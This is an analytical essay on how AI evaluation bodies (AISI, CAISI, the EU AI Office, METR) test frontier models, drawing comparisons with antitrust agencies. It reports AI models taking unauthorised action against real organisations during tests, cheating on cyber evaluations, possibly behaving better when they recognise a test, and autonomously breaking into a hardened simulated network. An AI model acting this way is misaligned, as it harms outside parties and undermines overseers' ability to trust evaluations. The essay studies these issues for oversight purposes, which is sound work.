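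Access has since become much better. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. But a peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block access to both models for anyone who was not an American citizen. If that is right, a foreign government can cut off Britain's access even when the developer wants to cooperate. AISI was still publishing research on an Anthropic model in October, so any interruption may have been short or had exceptions.

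AISI has research agreements with several companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its access is voluntary, but it lets AISI see how developers build their models. AISI also helps companies strengthen their safeguards. Its staff therefore help developers improve their models and also judge how safe those models are, a dual role much like that of FTC economists.

The EU doesn't need a developer's permission to evaluate its model. It can request documents, get access to the model, and order the developer to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. The rules cover any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and refusing a request for information can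 itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

None of the three bodies has anything like the waiting period in American merger law. The EU comes closest because it can restrict a model's sale, but a developer does not need its approval before a launch. A bad result from AISI or CAISI can delay a release only if the developer, or someone in government with other powers, acts on it. The President's reported order to Anthropic suggests the White House has such powers, or at least that companies will behave as if it does.

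### Who decides what to publish

AISI publishes extensively, including findings unfavourable to developers. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's list of publications. Six weeks later OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased version of the next model to test, so one unfavourable report did not end its access. A developer could still refuse access next time, and outsiders would have no way of knowing whether AISI had softened a report to avoid that.

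AISI has also published its own mistakes. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved this way, and described how it was making its tests more secure. AISI was quicker to admit a failure than the FTC had been to study its own decisions, although an incident that affects outsiders is hard to hide. AISI is part of a government department, so ministers could presumably stop it from publishing.

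In the United States, CAISI may already have been ordered to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports of such orders in a letter of 26 June 2026 to two White House officials. Earlier that month, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security that gave instructions to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies.

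The reported ban can't have covered everything, because in July CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and NIST's website lists CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. If the ban applied only to American models, the public would hear about the weaknesses of foreign products but not of the ones most Americans use. Secrecy has some justification, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. But it also leaves outsiders unable to judge the quality of the tests, just as they can't judge the secret opinions of the Commission's chief competition economist.

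The EU can demand more information than Britain or the United States, but the public may not see it because the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets.

### Testers who come from developers and go to them

AISI has recruited heavily from the companies whose models it tests. Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. A *New York Times* reporter who visited in May 2026 found former OpenAI and Google employees on the staff, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The American institute also recruited from OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who had led a research team there, became its head of AI safety in 2024.

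The evaluation bodies probably had to recruit from the leading AI companies at first, because few people elsewhere had worked with the most advanced models. Similarly, the FTC in 1955 could not have staffed a modern economics bureau from its own ranks. The recruits know how developers run their own tests and where they might cut corners, but they may also share their former colleagues' assumptions about which risks are serious.

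Staff who leave the institutes take different kinds of jobs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung left her full-time posts in September 2026 to become AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to the AI Taskforce, and also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on strategy at AISI, became the first CEO of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research foundation, according to its announcement *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

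These examples can't show how common each route is. None of the three bodies appears to publish how many of its testers leave each year or what share of those who leave join developers. Nobody outside the bodies seems to have traced the testers' careers, as the Revolving Door Project did for antitrust economists. Kelly's move is also not evidence of how she did her job at the institute.

The conflict-of-interest rules for staff at these bodies are mostly the general ones for public servants. AISI's advertisement for a director referred applicants to the Civil Service Code, and British officials who leave government may face delays or conditions on a new job. CAISI's employees are subject to the American restrictions on former officials, and the AI Office's staff to Article 16 of the EU's staff regulations.

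These rules fit AI testers imperfectly. The American limits on contacting old colleagues would not stop a former tester from helping a developer behind the scenes. If she knows what a secret test contains, she could help her new employer train a model to pass it. Rules on confidential information may forbid this, but violations would be hard to detect. A merger economist who changes sides also knows the agency's methods, but can't change the facts of the next merger to suit them.

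### A test on a simulated company network

In December 2026 AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a report by its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team on whether OpenAI's models could break into a well-protected company network without human help. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network where people or AI models can practise attacks without harming anyone.

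In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI warned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and it needed a harder test. It then spent five months designing and building a new test range, called Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

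Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, the designers had deliberately left a weak path for the models to find. In Zero Energy they left none and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Each model got a computer connected to the network and was told to gain control of the systems in the research part, without instructions on how to do it.

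The results were clear, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. De Zoete wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

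GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are enough to conclude that its true success rate on this network is very probably above three-quarters. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹², which is below 5 percent when *p* is less than about 0.78. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs gives about 0.76, but it leaves out runs that did not finish. If some of those stopped because the model was struggling, its true rate would be lower.

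All the runs used the same network, so more runs would not show how the models would do on company networks in general. The network was also unusual, as Zorz (2026) describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. It was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations now depend on. Real networks also tend to contain old and forgotten systems, which could make them easier to attack.

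Other conditions made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop people from using the models for attacks. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to signs of a break-in. AISI had also turned off one standard security feature because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. An alert security team might have stopped the models, particularly since most runs took many hours.

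AISI also disclosed that an error in the network's setup gave the models better initial access to the protected systems than intended, so they could skip a stage of the work. This weakens the claim that the models beat the network as designed. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

The test may also have understated the models' abilities because, as AISI noted, better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is probably the more urgent question for companies.

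AISI said that its results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level either by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability but provides little evidence of the first, since it was one simulated network. AISI was also checking OpenAI's claim against the company's own standard, while an antitrust agency checks a merger against a standard set by law.

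The dates show that the test had little formal power. AISI tested the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI, which had already rated the model Critical, launched it within about a week. AISI published its report on 1 December. OpenAI may have seen the results before the launch, but the company itself decided to go ahead.

Zero Energy has already lost some of its use because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra pass it every time. It can't show which of them is more capable, except by how long they take and how much they cost, or whether a later model is better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announces plans to test other developers' models, which would at least show whether OpenAI's are unusual. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, whereas antitrust economists have used some of their methods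 for decades.

### Joint tests and agreement between testers

National institutes have worked together almost since they began. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. They published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. They continued working together after the American institute's name and mission changed, and in July 2026 they found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber ability.

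A wider group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tries to agree on methods. In July 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The network published notes on areas of consensus and open questions in February 2026 and met in Seoul that July to continue the work. AISI has separate agreements with institutes or governments in several other countries, including Canada, France, Germany and Australia.

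A joint report shows that two institutes could agree on a text, but not whether they would have reached the same result separately. To find out, they would have to test the same model without seeing each other's results, then compare those results task by task. Suppose each gives a model the same 100 tasks and counts 40 successes. The totals match, but if only 20 of the successes are on the same tasks, the institutes disagree about 40 of the 100. The network's consensus on good practice is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the institutes' results agree.

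AISI's own research gives reasons to expect evaluators to disagree. Most tests limit how much computing a model can use on a task. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve and how fast AI seems to be improving. Two careful teams that set different limits could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. Results can also differ because testers often use one AI model to grade another's work. In July 2025 AISI published a statistical method for checking how reliable these automatic graders are.

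Models can also cheat, for instance by getting the right answer without doing the task. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability, and CAISI has written about the same problem. A team that misses the cheating will give the model a higher score than a team that catches it.

Shared software can reduce these differences. In 2024, AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, for anyone to use, and researchers around the world now run their tests on it. If two institutes use the same tools, they can more easily find out why their results differ. But they may also make the same mistakes, so a matching result is stronger evidence when it comes from a team with its own methods.

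## What AI evaluation bodies can and cannot take from the competition agencies

Competition agencies hired economists from an established university discipline, could force firms to hand over evidence, and had to defend their findings in court. The markets they studied took years to change. Most AI evaluation bodies have few of these advantages, so some lessons from the agencies' history apply to them only weakly.

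Nobody has tested those lessons on an AI body either. Proposals for AI testing usually draw on other regulators. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems for checking risky industries, including aviation and medical software. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) drew on auditing, medicines, nuclear safety and forensic science. Neither paper uses competition agencies as a model, so applying the economists' experience to AI testers is an inference.

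### Where the comparison is weak

AI testers do not yet have a common training, whereas FTC economists learned much the same methods as the professors who criticise the FTC's studies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that what counts as expertise in AI, especially in its large-scale risks, is far less settled than in nuclear safety. Much of the expertise is also inside the companies whose models need testing. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, that shared friends and ideas could produce an ideological "monoculture".

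This weakens the case for a separate office, which rests partly on the idea that a specialist manager can judge specialists' work. A chief scientist can check the code and statistics, but there is no accepted standard for how much danger a given test result proves. It also makes it harder to borrow leaders from universities, as the Antitrust Division and the European Commission do, because few professors have worked inside a leading developer. But the difference is one of degree, since economists had a settled discipline in 1970 and still changed their minds about concentrated markets within about ten years.

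AISI and CAISI's lack of legal powers matters more. The FTC could study hospital mergers because it could compel insurers to reveal what they paid. Judges exposed the errors in the European Commission's Airtours decision. AISI and CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over anything, and they don't have to prove their findings in court. The EU's AI Office can demand evidence, and a developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, but the office's powers are still new.

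AI evaluation bodies therefore can't count on opponents to find the flaws in their methods. A developer has good reason to challenge a result that makes its model look dangerous, but perhaps nobody will challenge one that makes it look safe. Competition agencies have a milder version of this problem, since few people sue over a merger that an agency has allowed. But a merging company can't keep the agency away from its next deal, whereas a developer can refuse AISI its next model, so AISI could lose more by criticizing frankly than the FTC ever did.

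The lesson about merger retrospectives applies less well to AI because models are replaced so quickly. The FTC's hospital work took 14 years to go from a task force to the appeal rulings of 2016. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so each would release about 84 models in 14 years. Even a two-year study would describe models that few people still used.

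AI testers have one advantage over economists, because a merger happens only once but testers can run the same model hundreds of times, as long as they can afford it and the developer keeps the model available. They can also study the company instead of the model. METR, an American non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, concluded in a June 2026 progress report that regular assessments of a whole company look much more promising than assessing one model at its launch. That conclusion concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Reviewers who return to the same company can check the previous judgement even though the models have changed.

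### Models from other regulators

Stein and colleagues asked when a government should test products itself and when it can leave testing to private auditors. They found that American public bodies do more of the work when failures can hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, the information is sensitive, and checking is expensive. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio equipment, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the firms.

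On this reasoning, Stein and colleagues want governments to take part directly in critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could review a developer's management and security. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, as in nuclear safety. AISI, with about 200, is approaching that size, but CAISI's budget would pay for far fewer. *Regulating AI Agents* reports a proposal to give the EU office's AI safety unit the equivalent of 100 full-time staff. The study's nine cases show how regulators divide the work now, but it didn't measure which division prevents the most accidents.

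Kalkar and colleagues prefer licensed private evaluators and focus on who pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. To avoid this, they would require developers to pay fees into a fund, much as drug companies help pay for the American government's review of their medicines. The fund's administrator would then choose and pay the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field and might benefit from such a system, but their argument about who should choose is sound. Competition agencies never solved this problem, since merging companies still hire the consultancies whose studies the agencies have to read.

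Some governments are already moving towards compulsory outside checks. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. At the current pace, a developer would release about three models between six-monthly assessments.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rightly objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its regulator. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices also face more social pressure than the FTC's embedded economists did, because those economists worked for the same agency as the lawyers around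 them.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends a civilian board of technical experts modelled on the independent agency that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The proposal is for a centralised AI project, but independent oversight could help CAISI too, because a department that promotes an industry probably shouldn't be the only one judging that industry's products.

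These proposals mostly address who should test AI systems and who should pay for the testing. The history of economists at competition agencies is more useful for deciding how to run an evaluation body once it has hired its specialists.

### Permanent staff, secondees and contractors

A simple calculation shows why it matters how long testers stay. Suppose that staff leave at a constant rate, that the average stay is *T* years, and that the body replaces everyone who leaves. The share of recruits still there after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*). Adding up the recruits of every past year gives the share of current staff with more than one year's service:

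∫₁^∞ e^(−*t*/*T*) d*t* ÷ ∫₀^∞ e^(−*t*/*T*) d*t* = e^(−1/*T*)

| | Average stay of two years | Average stay of six years |
|---|---|---|
| Share with over one year's service | 61% | 85% |
| Share with over three years' service | 22% | 61% |
| Recruits needed each year for a staff of 100 | 50 | 17 |

Both averages are illustrative, because the AI bodies don't appear to publish their turnover. Growth makes the shortage of experience worse. If the staff grows at a rate *g*, the share with more than a year's service falls to e^(−(1/*T* + *g*)). AISI's technical staff roughly tripled in two years, so *g* is about 0.55. At that rate, the share would be 35 percent with an average stay of two years and 49 percent with six. Even if nobody ever left, it would be only 58 percent. A young body that is expanding quickly will therefore be short of experienced people however well it treats its staff, and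 better retention will help mainly once the expansion slows.

Experience in AI evaluation also loses value faster than experience in antitrust, because knowing how a two-year-old model behaved may not help much with a new one. But a tester who has stayed for three years knows how test results can be misleading, which questions developers avoid, and what went wrong in earlier evaluations. A body with high turnover can preserve some of this knowledge by keeping good records.

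Secondees, who are on loan from another employer, bring recent knowledge but don't stay. Even if every loan lasts two years, at most about half of the secondees at any time have served more than a year. An economics professor on loan to the Antitrust Division goes back to a university, but a secondee from an AI developer goes back to a company that the evaluation body tests. Such a secondee shouldn't assess the employer's models or those of its rivals, since a harsh verdict on a rival could help the employer. That would exclude developers' secondees from much of the most important work. Borrowing staff from universities and security agencies is safer.

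Contractors are quick to hire and can supply rare skills, as SpecterOps did for AISI's Zero Energy range. But they take what they learned with them when they leave, and they may also want work from the developers. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore forbid evaluators to sell advice to the companies they evaluate. American law has put similar limits on financial auditors since 2002. AISI doesn't sell advice, but it helps developers with their safeguards, which creates a similar conflict.

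The best arrangement is probably a permanent core that designs the tests, keeps the records and signs the findings, with contractors building equipment and secondees advising. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that few fields have fiercer competition for talent, so this will be expensive. The FTC had a similar problem because it couldn't match consultancies' pay, but it could offer economists time for research and the chance to publish, and an AI body can offer both.

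### Independence and its costs

The table lists the probable drawbacks of each way of protecting testers. These are judgements based mainly on what happened at the competition agencies.

| Arrangement | Speed | Access to models | Cooperation with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation office | Two teams have to coordinate | Testers learn less about how developers build safeguards | Policy staff can ignore testers more easily |
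| Direct line to the decision-maker | The decision-maker reads two opinions | Developers may share less if early doubts go straight to ministers | Policy staff may share less with people who can go over their heads |
| Fixed term for the chief scientist | Each new chief needs time to learn the job | Developers have to build trust with a newcomer | Staff may wait out a chief they dislike |
| Recorded dissent, kept confidential | A few hours for each report | Almost none | Some awkwardness |
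| Published dissent | Security and legal checks delay publication | A developer may refuse the next test | Staff may write less frankly |

A separate office would mean something different at AISI from what it meant at the FTC, because testers already do most of AISI's work. It would make more sense to separate the people who judge a model from those who help its developer improve it. In the FTC's experience after 1955, the effect of structure can't be distinguished from that of its leaders' attitudes, so an AI body shouldn't expect a reorganisation to achieve much by itself.

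A direct line from AISI's chief research officer to ministers would be easier to set up. The officer could attach a one-page note to the director's advice, so that ministers would know when the two disagreed. Ministers could still reject the scientific advice, just as the Antitrust Division's economists were unable to stop the Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes unusually secure fixed terms for members of a new body that would judge who really controls AI developers. Members would serve three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. Their pay would come from a pool, and funders could see a judgement before publication only if it was about them. These rules would also protect an unpopular chief scientist.

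But a fixed term works less well for an AI body's chief scientist than for the Commission's chief economist. Three years covers about 18 releases from each leading developer, so the scientist would leave with a lot of useful knowledge. A professor can take such knowledge back to a university, but many AI scientists would want to take it to a developer. An AI body that copies the Commission's fixed term should also limit which jobs the scientist can take next, and it may have to pay for that restriction. A fixed term also doesn't stop people from leaving early, as CAISI's director did after three months.

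Recording disagreements gives the most protection for the least burden. The body could keep them confidential at first and publish them after a year, when most of the models would be out of date and publication would do little commercial harm. Outsiders would then learn more than they do from the Commission, which keeps its chief economist's opinions secret. Some details, such as how to get around a safeguard, would have to stay secret for longer.

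AISI has no statutory basis, so ministers could end any of these arrangements whenever they chose. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the institute's resilience as "strained", partly for this reason.

### Checking whether the tests work

An AI body could protect time for research, as the FTC did for some of its economists. Protecting 20 percent of the time of 30 testers would take up the equivalent of six full-time jobs, and managers will be tempted to take that time back when a launch date approaches. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that AISI's trends report describes models whose abilities exceed the evaluators' expertise. Testers who spend all their time running existing tests will probably fall further behind the models.

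That time would be best spent finding out whether test results predict what models do in real use. Kalkar and colleagues point to American nuclear regulators, who want companies to compare their computer predictions of reactor accidents with experimental data. An AI body could write down its predictions before a model's launch and check them six months later.

Suppose testers expect serious misbehaviour from 8 of 20 models, and six months later developers have recorded it in 6 of those 8 and in 3 of the other 12. The tests were informative, because the models that failed them were three times as likely to misbehave, but they missed a third of the models that did. Merger retrospectives can rarely score an agency's predictions this clearly, because the agency can't observe how the mergers it blocked would have turned out.

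AI evaluation bodies face a similar problem. A developer may add safeguards after a model tests badly, so the model causes less harm than the testers predicted. The testers could account for this by also counting the attempts to cause harm that the safeguards blocked, but the developer holds those records.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* warns that a country with one expert body may have nobody else able to check that body's evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for outside teams to repeat tests, and neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluators could veto this work. They also want evaluators to record their question and methods before testing begins, so that anyone repeating the work can see whether the first team changed its approach after looking at the results.

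Developers worry that outsiders will leak their models, and testers worry that developers will train models to pass a test they have seen. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent audit that dealt with both worries. The audit group AVERI tested Google's Gemini by sending encrypted questions into a secure part of Google's computers. Google couldn't read the questions, AVERI couldn't see the model's internal parameters, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The method could let several institutes test one model separately. But AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so the public learned little about Gemini beyond the fact that it could be tested this way.

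Two teams can also examine the same evidence. After Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cyber test, AISI and the developer published separate analyses together, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Comparing such analyses can show whether two teams interpret the transcripts the same way, but estimating how often the model would take unauthorised action again would require new runs.

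An AI body also needs more than one way of measuring risk. Suppose two methods each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both miss it only 4 percent of the time, but if they fail for the same reason, both miss it 20 percent of the time and the second method adds nothing. Tests can share a failure because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Ten different tests could all fail this way, so an eleventh would add less than records of real use or studies of a model's internal workings, which are more likely to fail for other reasons.

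### METR's reviews and the evidence it could not publish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

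Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement that the risk was low is therefore much less reassuring than it first appears, because it holds only until the models become more capable.

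The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. A reviewer with this access can judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. It can also tell the public whether the unpublished evidence is more or less favourable than the published evidence, though readers still have to take that judgement on trust.

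Such a reviewer can't find evidence that the company left out of its internal report, perhaps without knowing it. This had just happened at Anthropic. In July the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during tests, and found three. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which turned up only in August, while staff were collecting material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for outside review exposed the error before the reviewers had read anything. A reviewer who saw only a written summary could not have noticed it. Similarly, when investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined OpenAI, major findings emerged only after the company supplied fuller data, according to *Agent Risks and Oversight*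 (2026).

METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it saw. It could state its main conclusions freely. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

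The private data affected METR's judgement. In a companion review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check that claim. The redactions were not inevitable. In a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, METR reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The later subject was more commercially sensitive, which may explain the difference.

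METR's independence is open to question. It takes no payment from companies for its assessments, but it accepts free access and computing credits from them. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to developers' employees, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it from reviewing Anthropic. Even so, METR said in May 2026 that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it was critical again in October. But in the reviews of Anthropic's August report it agreed that the risk was low, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would let it publish the opposite conclusion. METR also works with AISI and advises the EU's AI Office, so its agreement with either is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies would be.

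Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's assessment, and the company declined on commercial grounds. On 4 December he asked again, requesting a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The request is reasonable, because the risk of helping competitors is a much weaker argument against showing the text to a committee in private than against publishing it.

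American merger law deals with reluctant companies more effectively, because a firm that withholds evidence delays its own deal. The nearest substitute for AISI and CAISI is a proposal by Kalkar and colleagues to let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company can't pass by withholding it. AISI could adopt this rule without new legislation and name the evidence it requested but did not receive. A developer might then refuse the next test, but AISI could publish that refusal too.
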